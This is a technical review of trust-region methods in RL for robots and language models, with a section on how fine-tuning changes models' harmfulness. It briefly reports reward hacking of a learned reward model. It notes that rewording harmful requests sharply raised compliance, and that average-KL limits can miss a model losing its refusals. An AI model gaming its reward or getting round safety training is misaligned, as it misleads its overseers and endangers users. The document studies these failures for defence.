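This result partly supports trust regions. All three algorithms kept each new policy close to the last one on average, even PPO, whose objective has no KL term. Achiam's version of the improvement theorem uses this kind of average closeness. But the updates were still far too large for the theorem to apply, and too large for a shift bound. Over 100 steps of an episode, 0.07 nats per step adds up to 7 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound above 2 nats. None of the algorithms controlled the maximum ratio, which would have to be limited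 to protect against rare harms.

Several variants of PPO add the missing push back toward the old policy. Truly PPO, by Wang and colleagues, subtracts five times the KL from the objective when the sample's term in the surrogate has improved and the state's KL exceeds a threshold, usually 0.03. With ten seeds per task, its average reward late in training was about 25% higher than PPO's on Walker2d and 15% higher on Hopper, but 6% lower on Swimmer. Wang and colleagues also prove that a version of the method never lowers the return, but the proof requires the largest KL over all states and TRPO's coefficient, which was 39,600 in the earlier example. The experiments used a coefficient of 5.

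Sun and colleagues drop clipping and stop reusing a batch once the average of $|r_t - 1|$ passes a threshold. That average is twice the total variation distance between the old and new policies, so the rule limits this distance directly. Their method beat PPO across many control tasks. *Directional-Clamp PPO* (2025) penalises ratios more steeply when they have moved the wrong way, such as when a good action has become less likely, to pull them back towards 1. It also reports higher scores than PPO. These gains are evidence that limiting the step helps, even though PPO's clipping limits it badly.

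### Does the surrogate predict the reward?

An improvement theorem is useful only if the surrogate is accurate close to the old policy. To check this, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, moved the weights along an update direction and a random direction, and computed the surrogate and the true reward at each point. They used up to a million state–action pairs per point for the true reward, whereas an ordinary update uses about 2,000.

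Early in training, the surrogate and the true reward agreed fairly well. Later, with the usual number of samples, moving in directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. More samples largely fixed this for TRPO, but PPO's later steps consistently lowered the true reward even when the surrogate was well estimated. This is direct evidence against improvement at every step, although the agents kept improving over the run as a whole. PPO's clipped step may not be the only cause of the difference, because only the PPO agents trained on clipped and rescaled rewards.

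The inputs to the surrogate were also poor. Ilyas and colleagues compared ordinary gradient estimates with one computed from ten million pairs. On Humanoid, their directions were only weakly correlated, and in some cases the correlation was zero or negative. On Walker2d, the value model fitted its training targets closely but missed the true returns by about 50%. Errors of this size would make the penalty for wrong advantages in Achiam's theorem enormous. The value model still helped, since agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward.

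### A larger ablation that supports the trust region

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. They built over 50 design choices into one program and sorted them into eight groups. In each experiment they randomly varied the choices in one group and held the rest at good values. They ran each configuration with three seeds and scored it by its average reward throughout training, which favours fast learners.

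Some seemingly minor choices again had large effects. Initialising the policy's last layer with smaller weights raised the score on Humanoid by 66%, and observation normalisation was crucial on every task except Hopper. But the choices that mattered were somewhat different from before. Annealing the learning rate made little difference except on one task, where it added 15%, and value clipping made results worse.

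When every method had good implementation details, the choice of algorithm still mattered. PPO's objective performed best on four tasks and was among the best on the fifth. The two objectives that didn't limit how far the new policy could move from the old one did worst on all five, and Andrychowicz and colleagues call trust-region optimisation "crucial" for learning from few samples. Adding a KL penalty to PPO rarely helped, possibly because clipping already served the same purpose. These results are consistent with those of Engstrom and colleagues if some limit on the update is necessary but its exact form matters less than the surrounding code.

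Poor enforcement may also be why implementation details matter so much. In *Differentiable Trust Region Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Otto, Becker and colleagues (2021) put the limit inside the network. If the policy's average action in some state lies too far from the old one, a final layer moves it back to the edge of the trust region. This limits the change in each state separately, which is closer to the original theorem than TRPO's limit on the average change across states. The researchers report results similar to or better than those of existing methods, and describe their method as "almost agnostic to specific implementation choices". The layer works for bell-shaped distributions over continuous actions, and training can still enforce the limit only in states that the agent has visited.

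The performance of ordinary PPO still depends on how it is coded. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compared five popular PPO implementations on 56 environments. Three reached superhuman scores in half of their trials, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%.

### When the network stops telling states apart

Moalla and colleagues studied a failure that one might expect trust regions to prevent. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four MuJoCo tasks, with five seeds per setting, and tested two types of activation function on the MuJoCo tasks. They tracked the feature rank, the number of dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the network's last hidden layer.

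The policy's rank fell in five of the six games and seven of the eight MuJoCo settings. Performance eventually collapsed in three games and three of the four MuJoCo tasks, and more passes over each batch made the collapse happen sooner. In a collapsed network, nearly all the neurons in the last hidden layer were inactive, so the policy chose actions almost at random, regardless of the state. By then the network had also lost much of its ability to learn, and it did not recover.

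The two-state example suggests why clipping could not prevent this. When the network represents different states in almost the same way, an update for one state also changes the policy for the others, so switching off a single sample's gradient has little effect. In the data, ratios below the lower clipping limit fell much further below it around the collapse. While the representation was still rich, its quality had no clear relationship to the size of the violations, so this mechanism explains extreme violations better than ordinary ones.

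As a remedy, Moalla and colleagues penalised changes during each round in the inputs to the neurons of the last hidden layer, or of all the hidden layers. This reduced the ratio violations, and the collapse no longer occurred in the two games where they highlight the effect. They caution that their networks were small and had no normalisation layers, and that they did not test Transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

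### Differences from a pretrained model

All of these results come from small agents. The policies that Engstrom and colleagues trained had two hidden layers of 64 units, or about 30,000 weights on Humanoid. Their main comparison covers three walking and hopping tasks. The Humanoid agents may have been at an early stage of learning, since PPO scored 806 there, while Wang and colleagues' PPO agents averaged about 6,600 late in a run of 20 million steps.

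Most of the nine details have no direct counterpart in language-model training. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights in a fixed architecture, and the model reads tokens, so initialisation, tanh activations and both treatments of observations don't apply. Value clipping is irrelevant to GRPO, which has no value model. GRPO does still scale rewards, by dividing by the standard deviation, and the learning rate and gradient clipping still matter. Numerical precision is not among the nine, but it made more difference than the algorithm in Qi and colleagues' language-model runs. A robot ablation therefore can't show which details will matter for a language model, or how much.

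The argument about clipping carries over to language models because it relies only on shared weights and gradient steps, but it doesn't establish how far the ratios drift. A pretrained model starts with a rich representation, so the collapse that Moalla and colleagues describe seems less likely at the beginning of fine-tuning, but their experiments provide no evidence about the end of a long run.

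The starting point also changes what a bad step can destroy. A randomly initialised robot starts with no skills, and anything it learns earns reward, so losing a skill lowers its score. A pretrained model already has abilities and habits that the current reward does not measure. These experiments recorded reward, ratios and divergences on the training task, so they test improvement and, to a lesser extent, how far the policy shifts. These measurements might not show that a model had lost an unrewarded habit, such as refusing dangerous requests.

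## Controlled experiments on language models

PPO's clipping rule is much stricter with rare tokens than with common ones. In an example from Qi and colleagues, it blocks a rare token whose probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.01 (a ratio of 100) but not a common one whose probability has fallen from 0.99 to 0.80 (a ratio of 0.81).

Their algorithm, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), measures the shift in probability instead of the ratio. Like PPO, it blocks only updates that would push a token further from its rollout probability, but it blocks them when the divergence at that position exceeds a threshold. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the usual version splits the vocabulary into the sampled token and everything else. The total variation is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, which is 0.0099 for the rare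 token and 0.19 for the common one.

With a threshold of 0.15, DPPO blocks the common token's fall and lets the rare token keep rising, while PPO does the reverse. In most of their larger runs, however, Qi and colleagues set the threshold to 0.2, which allows both changes. The KL version of DPPO would still block the common token's fall, which is about 0.18 nats, because its threshold is 0.05 nats.

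DPPO may be less safe than PPO in one respect, because it limits rare tokens more loosely. With a threshold of 0.2, a token whose probability is one in a million can become 200,000 times as likely before DPPO blocks further increases. PPO stops raising that token's probability at 1.2 times its original value, although updates for other tokens can still raise it further. The looser limit that helps a model learn unlikely but useful steps in a proof would equally help it learn an unlikely but harmful behaviour.

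### A test that a stable method should pass

Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 1,460 solvable mathematics problems from the earlier comparison of number formats. A stable algorithm should reach close to 100% accuracy on these problems. Each round used 64 problems, with eight responses per problem, and took four gradient steps. The runs used the coarse BF16 format because it makes instabilities easier to see.

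Two methods without a trust region collapsed: a policy gradient with importance weights, and the same method with the weights capped at 3, which is equivalent to CISPO. MiniRL, a variant of PPO, also collapsed despite its clipping. DPPO reached nearly perfect reward with either total variation or KL divergence. In the runs that collapsed, the mismatch between the training and inference engines had been growing, but it stayed small under DPPO.

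These runs are evidence that, at least in BF16, a trust region is necessary even at the tiny learning rates of language-model training, which are often about one millionth.

MiniRL differs from DPPO in two ways. It clips ratios, and like standard GRPO software it computes them from the training engine's recomputed probabilities instead of the inference engine's. To separate the two differences, Qi and colleagues switched the stable KL version of DPPO to the recomputed probabilities. The mismatch between the engines grew and training collapsed. This is the cleanest result in the paper because nothing else changed. Using the inference engine's probabilities also saves the recomputation, which they put at about 25% of training compute.

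Anchoring the ratio to the inference engine's probabilities isn't always enough. In the VeXact experiments, GRPO's reward still fell to about 0.4 with this anchor. The way GRPO measures distance may explain the drop. If rounding changes a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the ratio is 2, which can trigger clipping even though the probability shifted by only 0.0001.

### The few updates that cause the collapse

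To find out which updates destabilise training, Qi and colleagues started from the unstable policy gradient and looked for the smallest mask that would stabilise it. They succeeded with a mask that blocked a token only if the response had scored badly and the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. Training still collapsed eventually when the threshold was 0.8 or the mask used recomputed probabilities.

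At most 0.5% of updates were beyond the 0.5 threshold. Blocking them prevented the collapse, which is stronger evidence that they contributed to it than the rise in their share when the reward became more erratic. Qi and colleagues suggest that penalizing a token to which the model assigns high probability may damage its existing knowledge. That is plausible, but this experiment doesn't test it.

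This result bears on an earlier disagreement about RLHF. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* (2023), Zheng, Dou and colleagues compared many implementation choices for PPO and concluded that constraints on the policy were the key to making it work. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues found instead that PPO clipped less than 5% of the time in RLHF runs, and that removing the clipping did no harm. In the sanity test, however, half a per cent of updates made the difference between success and collapse, so a limit that rarely acts can still be necessary. Removing clipping was probably safer in the RLHF runs because they started from a well-trained model and had a KL penalty.

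The mask that was enough for stability permits changes about 4,000 times larger than the theorem's quadratic improvement bound allows for a response of 4,096 tokens, and it does not limit increases at all. A trust region can evidently prevent a collapse even when it is far too loose to guarantee improvement.

### Larger runs

Qi and colleagues then trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems in five settings, four with a mixture-of-experts model of 30 billion parameters and one with a dense model of 8 billion. They tested the models on AIME, an American mathematics competition. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit and ended with higher scores in all five settings. GRPO collapsed in one setting and CISPO in another. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens instead of only the sampled one made little difference to DPPO. Total variation thresholds between 0.10 and 0.20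 worked about equally well.

The most informative comparison tests routing replay, a technique that records the experts the inference engine used and makes the training engine use the same ones. Qi and colleagues ran each method with and without it, much as Engstrom and colleagues swapped code-level details between PPO and TRPO on simulated robots. DPPO without routing replay beat the other methods with it, and adding routing replay improved DPPO further. In this case, the update rule mattered more than the implementation detail, whereas the robot experiments had suggested the opposite.

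All methods in the larger runs, including DPPO, capped the importance weights at 5, even though capping them at 3 made training collapse sooner in the small test.

### Masking whole responses

Li and colleagues tested their trust region masking, which drops entire responses, on an 8-billion-parameter model. They compared two criteria, the largest KL at any token and the average KL per token.

| Limit on the largest KL | Limit on the average KL | Result |
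|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | Stable |
| None | 0.001 | Stable |
| 0.1 | None | Failed |
| None | 0.002 | Failed |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | Stable |

The two limits fail separately but work together, which suggests that training can go wrong in two ways. A limit on the maximum catches a single extreme token, and a limit on the average catches many small changes that accumulate. However, the evidence comes from one model and one mathematics dataset, and only a factor of two separates success from failure. Over 4,096 tokens, even the stable average limit of 0.001 nats is too loose to give a useful bound on the shift.

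Li and colleagues point out that masking by the maximum rejects long responses more often, because they contain more tokens that could exceed the limit. If each token independently had a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding it, the mask would reject about 10% of responses with 1,000 tokens but 80% of those with 16,000, so the model would learn mainly from its short responses.

Mao and colleagues later compared both criteria with other methods on four Qwen3 models. The scores are average percentages on three years of AIME. CPPO, their own method, sets stricter limits for early tokens.

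| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, raised upper limit | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| CISPO | 28.8 | 11.9 | 29.6 | Collapsed |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Whole-response mask, largest KL | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Whole-response mask, average KL | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

The mask on the largest KL is closest to the theorem, and Li and colleagues prove that an average cannot control the maximum. Yet the mask on the average KL did better on all four models, and on the largest model the mask on the maximum scored far below GRPO. Responses in that run could be up to 16,000 tokens long, so the bias against long responses may partly explain the low score.

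Small differences in this table mean little. Each score is based on 90 problems with 16 attempts each, so CISPO's lead of 0.6 points over DPPO on the first model is about nine correct answers out of 1,440. Mao and colleagues also report each run's best score within a fixed number of steps, which favours runs that fluctuate. The failures on the 30-billion-parameter model are much too large to be this kind of noise.

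CPPO's lead over DPPO is better supported, because the two methods used the same divergence and basic threshold. Used alone, each of CPPO's two mechanisms also beat DPPO. When Mao and colleagues shuffled the per-token thresholds across positions, performance fell, which suggests that being stricter early in a response helps. The theorem predicts this, even though its numerical bound is vacuous at these lengths.

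### Alternatives to blocking a gradient

Clipping and masking discard the gradient of a token that has moved too far. Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, instead replace the new distribution with the closest one that satisfies a KL limit. The replacement is a weighted geometric mean of the old and new distributions:

$$\pi_{\text{projected}} \;\propto\; \left(\mu^{\eta}\,\pi\right)^{1/(1+\eta)}$$

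The software chooses $\eta$ separately at each position so that the result just meets the limit. For example, if an update changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the KL from the old policy is 0.37 nats. With $\eta = 1$, the projected probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the KL is 0.13 nats. The gradient passes through this calculation, so the token still contributes to learning. To save memory, the software keeps only the most likely tokens, and five to ten usually cover 99.999% of the probability.

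TROLL applies its projection only inside the training objective, so its limit is exact only for the projected policy. Users get the unprojected network, which an extra term pulls towards the projection.

Becker and colleagues compared the projection with clipping for five ways of estimating advantages, on two models and three sets of problems, and the projection did better in 28 of 30 comparisons. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, accuracy on held-out problems was 69.1% with the projection and 64.0% with clipping. Both methods affected about the same fraction of tokens, so the gain did not come from restraining more of them. Six of the 28 comparisons were against GSPO with clipping, which scored zero on one model. The zero score probably reflects the settings in this comparison, since the Qwen team trained its own models successfully with GSPO. The tests covered only dense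 models with up to 14 billion parameters, not mixture-of-experts models, where the mismatch is worst.

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps PPO's clipping but calculates a different clipping interval for each token from a single divergence limit. For total variation with a limit of $\delta$, a token with rollout probability $p$ gets the interval from $1-\delta/p$ to $1+\delta/p$, which is DPPO's rule for the sampled token. The experiments use KL with a limit of 0.05 nats. If the old policy comes first in the KL, as in TRPO, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 7.8%, compared with 1.2% under ordinary PPO. A token at 90% can fall only to about 78%, compared with 72% under ordinary PPO.

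They trained four models three times each. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

| Model | GRPO, symmetric clipping | Upper limit raised to 1.28 | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen, 3B | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen, 7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| Llama, 8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

On three of the four models, raising a single constant in ordinary clipping gives about two-thirds to three-quarters of BandPO's gain. BandPO's lead also depends on its own constant, the KL limit. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 22.0 with a limit of 0.05, but 20.4 with 0.03 and 20.3 with 0.10, both slightly below the simpler method's 20.5. These results hardly justify the paper's claim that clipping limits should be rigorously derived, since the theory does not supply the value of 0.05.

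Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, turn DPPO's mask into a smooth penalty. While an update moves a token away from its rollout probability, its gradient is multiplied by

$$w_t = 1 - \frac{|\pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \mu(y_t \mid s_t)|}{\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, the gradient has half its strength after a shift of 0.1 and falls to zero at 0.2. At 0.3 it has half strength in the opposite direction and pulls the token back, which neither PPO nor DPPO does. The researchers report more stable and efficient training across model sizes, architectures and number formats. They also found that ordinary KL or total-variation penalties can do worse, because their gradients again depend on the probability ratio.

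### Where the experiments disagree

All of these papers report that a better trust region improves training, but they disagree about what makes it better.

The experiments conflict most clearly over clipping. Li and colleagues found that training was less stable with PPO's clipping than with unclipped importance weights, but in the sanity test the unclipped method was the one that needed a mask. These results could both be true if clipping blocks many harmless updates to rare tokens and misses the few updates that cause damage. Clipping would then be a poor limit, but that wouldn't show that limits are unnecessary.

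Li and colleagues also argue that a method acting on single tokens cannot restore the guarantee, so one has to drop the entire response. They are right about the theorem, but DPPO and CPPO, which act on single tokens, trained the largest model more reliably than the mask based on the largest KL did.

Researchers also disagree about capping importance weights. Qi and colleagues found it harmful, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, make it one of the three components of a method they describe as stable and scalable. A cap also helped in the earlier comparison of number formats, where it delayed the collapse of GRPO and raised its peak performance. The effect of capping probably depends on the rest of the training setup.

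It is also unclear how much a smooth penalty adds. Mao and colleagues found that a soft version of their mask did about as well as the hard one. But the soft mask only weakens the gradient near the limit, while the penalty from Yao, Zhou and colleagues reverses it beyond the limit, so the two results don't contradict each other.

DPPO's test for direction is open to question because the mask acts only if the sampled token is moving away from its old probability, and one token doesn't show whether the whole distribution is moving away. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates this test from the measurement of distance, which DPPO improved. Xiangxin Zhou co-wrote this paper and those on DPPO, CPPO and the smooth penalty, so their agreement on the general approach is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

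### Ablations of the details

*Tricks or Traps?* (2025) kept a simple update rule and tested popular techniques around it one at a time in a single framework, mainly on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. PPO's ordinary clipped objective, used without a value model, beat both GRPO and DAPO after two changes. The first was to subtract the average reward for each question but divide by the standard deviation over the whole batch. The second was to average the loss over tokens instead of responses. Several techniques worked only for some models. For example, raising the upper clipping limit helped models that were already post-trained but did little for base models.

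The way the loss is averaged changes what the model learns. GRPO first averages over the tokens in each response. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, each token in the long answer gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in the short one, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers. Averaging over all tokens in the batch gives each token the same weight, but the long answer then has ten times the influence of the short one.

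The largest study of this kind is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It fitted an S-shaped curve of performance against compute for each training recipe, which separates how fast a recipe learns from the level it eventually reaches. Loss averaging, advantage normalisation and the order of the training questions mostly affected speed. Computing the network's output layer in 32-bit precision raised the estimated final pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. The CISPO and GSPO update rules both reached a clearly higher level than DAPO's clipping.

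The study's final recipe, ScaleRL, uses CISPO, and one run trained stably for 100,000 GPU-hours. CISPO has no trust region in the sense of Qi and colleagues, and it collapsed in their experiments and on Mao and colleagues' largest model. ScaleRL's 32-bit output layer may explain the difference, because it reduces the mismatch between the two engines. If so, a trust region is necessary only when something else in the system creates a mismatch between the engines. The earlier FP16 experiments support this explanation, since the differences between algorithms almost vanished once the mismatch was small. But the recipes differ in many other ways, and only an experiment that varies both the precision and the update rule could settle the question.

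### Opposite effects of the two clipping limits

PPO's two clipping limits also affect the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over tokens. Training with low entropy tends to stall because the model keeps producing the same solutions. According to Li, Wang and colleagues, an analysis by Park and colleagues found that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. When the limits are symmetric, the upper one has the larger effect, so entropy falls even if the rewards are random.

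Large ratios occur mostly at rare tokens. The upper limit restricts how much the probability of a rewarded rare token can rise, so probability concentrates on the tokens that were already likely. The lower limit stops a badly scored rare token from disappearing, which preserves variety. In the BandPO experiments, the upper limit on tokens with probabilities below 0.2 accounted for about 20% of all clipping under fixed limits, and for 60% early in a run with symmetric limits. BandPO almost eliminated this clipping without clipping fewer tokens overall, and the final entropy was 0.2 instead of 0.02.

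Qi and colleagues removed the upper and lower limits, separately and together, for tokens with probabilities below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made the model learn much faster at first, but then its entropy collapsed and its performance dropped. Removing both made learning fast and stable. These results fit the analysis by Park and colleagues, but they cast doubt on the usual explanation for raising only the upper limit, which is that rare tokens need room to become more likely. Letting rare tokens become less likely seems to matter more for learning speed.

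Clipping is supposed to restrict how far the reward can move the policy, but it also moves the policy in a direction that the reward doesn't determine, since the effect appears even with random rewards. This complicates the idea that clipping is a neutral safeguard.

### Trust region or implementation detail

In language-model training, the trust region and the implementation details overlap, so it is hard to say which of them decides the outcome. The best example is a change of anchor, the policy from which the divergence is measured. In code, this change only replaces one array of stored probabilities with another, and a paper might not mention it. But the theorem's proof requires the divergence to be measured from the policy that generated the data, and the choice of anchor decided whether DPPO trained successfully or collapsed.

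Numerical precision also affects whether the theorems' conditions hold, because the theorems assume that the two engines agree at the start of each round. Loss averaging does too, since the surrogate objective in the theorems is a sum over tokens, and GRPO changes that objective by dividing by response length. Many of the details that matter most are therefore places where the software departs from the theorems' conditions. On simulated robots, by contrast, most of the influential details, such as how to initialise the network, had no counterpart in the theory.

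Users of verl, an open training framework, can switch between DPPO and ordinary clipping by changing a single setting, according to its documentation page *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)* (2026).

Some control over the largest shifts seems to matter when the engines disagree, but a system with little mismatch can probably do without an explicit limit. The theory has helped teams choose what to measure and from which policy, but not where to set the thresholds. Every team found its thresholds by trial and error, at values where the bounds are vacuous.

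These experiments also evaluate methods almost entirely by training stability and the number of mathematics or programming problems the model solves. They hardly ever estimate the improvement bound and rarely test whether the model has become more willing to help with harmful requests.

Qi and colleagues also used a learned reward model to train a model with 4 billion parameters. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an automatic judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model. After 150 steps, the average reward was 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO. The win rate, adjusted for response length, rose from 59.4% before training to 80.9% with DPPO, slightly above the 77.1% with GRPO.

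DPPO's reward had climbed to 70.3 by step 450, but later versions of the model scored lower on AlpacaEval than the one from step 150. Qi and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking and report results for the earlier version. Training was stable throughout and the reward kept rising, so they needed a test outside the training objective to tell when to stop.

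## Safety measured before and after fine-tuning

To test whether training made models less safe, Cho and colleagues gave them the same 1,418 harmful prompts before and after. The prompts came from five test sets and covered subjects such as hate speech and physical danger. A classifier labelled each response harmful or harmless. For six models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the harm rate fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. For two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers, it rose by 24.8 points.

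### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

The first of these averages depends heavily on one starting model. The table shows harm rates on the largest test set, 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails collection, and the change in harm rate across all five sets, weighting every prompt equally.

| Starting model | Training | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | Change, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
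| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% | −20.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, programming | 14.3% | 14.9% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% | +4.0 |
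| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% | +34.3 |

Both falls in harmfulness start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that already gave harmful answers to 63% of the BeaverTails prompts, so it had little safety to preserve. The other four models trained by reinforcement learning all became slightly more harmful, by 2.4 points on average. Most of these increases could be noise, but the 32-billion-parameter model's rise on BeaverTails is almost four times its standard error. A second classifier, which scores harm from 0 to 4, also rated that model more harmful (1.09 before, 1.35 after), but it rated the programming model safer.

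Cho and colleagues tested only whether harm had increased, and they took p-values close to 1 as evidence that safety held. Two large falls in harm in the pool can produce such a p-value even if every model with safety training got a little worse.

Reinforcement learning still did much less damage to safety than imitation from the same 32-billion-parameter start. But the comparison is confounded because the imitation models used different training data and learned far more. The starting model solved 4 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the reinforcement-learning model solved 5, and the two imitation models solved 18 and 16. The reinforcement-learning model may have stayed fairly safe because it barely changed.

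Nobody measured how far fine-tuning had moved any of these models. Cho and colleagues used only one KL coefficient for each model size, so their results can't show that a small divergence kept the harm rate low. Their safety theorem doesn't show this either, because it covers the training questions and not these requests.

### The OLMo 3 checkpoints

OLMo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released weights from several stages of training. Latif and colleagues tested twelve of its 7-billion-parameter checkpoints. Five of them, called RL-Zero, come from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, each with different training data and objectives. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on two sets of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate.

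| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| RL-Zero, programming | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |

If these figures are right, reinforcement learning doesn't have a single effect on safety. But comparing released checkpoints doesn't isolate the cause, because the data, objectives and prompt format all differ. The base model received plain text to continue, while the later models received a chat format. There is also only one model per recipe, so a second run might have given a different result.

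The choice of judge is an even bigger problem. The rates above come from one Claude model, Haiku. In a separate comparison with a different protocol, Haiku again gave the general RL-Zero model a higher unsafe rate than the base model (67% against 50%). The other two judges rated the general model as safer: a GPT model gave rates of 31% for the general model and 33% for the base model, and Claude Opus gave 21% and 28%. Latif and colleagues also ran one checkpoint twice with the same settings and got 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, so differences of about one percentage point mean little.

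The results differ for the main OLMo 3 pipelines because these begin with supervised fine-tuning. In the branch that produces an ordinary assistant, this stage cut the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench from the base model's 39.0% to 3.0%. Preference training then raised the rate to 5.3%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 3.9%. On AILuminate, reinforcement learning raised the unsafe rate slightly, from 8.9% to 9.8%. By far the largest change in behaviour was therefore an improvement, which a tight limit on the distance from the base model would have prevented.

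Safety can also change without any training. Qwen3 models have a switch that makes them reason before answering, and turning it on raised the unsafe rate of the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 31.7% to 40.8%. Rewording the requests had an even larger effect. A small Qwen2.5 model fulfilled 13.1% of the original SORRY-Bench requests, but 91.5% when they were rewritten in the most effective of 20 styles. A three-point change on the original wording is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to a determined attacker.

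### Safety in the first few tokens

A refusal usually becomes clear within a few words. Latif and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Xiangyu Qi and others (not the Qi who led the work on DPPO) that safety training can mainly affect the opening tokens of a response. If the model does not refuse there, it may continue much as it would have without safety training.

*SafeCOMM* (2025) looked for this pattern in three models fine-tuned on telecommunications data. On unsafe telecommunications prompts, it measured the per-token KL between each model and a base model without safety training. The KL was high for the first few tokens, then fell quickly. This fits the idea of shallow safety training, although some of the fall would probably occur anyway, because both models are given the same preceding text, and the more of a harmful answer that text contains, the fewer plausible continuations there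 are. Whether a larger KL indicates more or less safety depends on the reference model. Here the reference was unsafe, so a larger KL meant that more of the safety training had survived.

Average KL is a poor warning of lost safety when the change is concentrated in a few tokens. Suppose a model opens its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 99% of the time, and an update cuts this to 10%. If nothing else changes, the KL is about 2.2 nats with the old policy first and 3.8 nats with the new one first, all of it at the first token. Averaged over a 4,096-token response, either figure is less than 0.001 nats per token. That is within the average limit at which Li and colleagues' whole-response masking was stable, so a model could lose nearly all its refusals in one update without exceeding the limit. For a 50-token refusal, the average would be at least 0.04 nats per token, because a shorter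 response dilutes the change less. A limit on the largest KL at any token would catch the change at either length, provided the batch contained a dangerous request, which a batch of mathematics questions doesn't.

Some defences therefore put the penalty where the safety behaviour is. *Shape it Up* describes an earlier method, Deep Token, that applies hand-set KL penalties to the first five tokens. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* instead lets a guard model, trained to recognise unsafe text, read each training response as it unfolds. The guard model scores the response after each group of tokens. If it gives the text up to the end of a group a probability $v$ of being safe, the loss on the tokens in that group is

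$$v \times \text{imitation loss} + (1-v)\,\lambda \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The model learns normally from safe passages, while the second term pulls it back towards the reference policy on unsafe ones. This also protects later parts of the response, which a penalty on the first five tokens would miss. The method depends on the guard model, which can mistake harmful passages for safe ones.

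### KL on harmful prompts

*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) computes the penalty, the KL from the original model, on a set of safety prompts while the model learns its new task from other data. It argues that training on example refusals teaches only the words of those refusals, whereas matching the original model's whole distribution preserves more of what it learned about safety.

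There is some evidence that divergence on such prompts tracks damage to safety. *DataShield* (2026) ranked harmless-looking training examples by how much they were likely to weaken a model's safety, then fine-tuned one model on the 1,000 riskiest and another on the 1,000 least risky. The first model gave harmful responses in several categories. The second stayed very close to the original model in KL on a set of harmful prompts. The amount of data can't explain the difference, since both runs used the same number of examples. But two groups are too few to show how much harm to expect from a given KL divergence.

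The direction in which the weights move also matters. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked the weights during fine-tuning on benign data. As safety declined, the weights drifted further along directions associated with dangerous behaviour, but their position along directions associated with safe behaviour did not change. Two models could therefore be equally far from their starting weights and still differ in safety.

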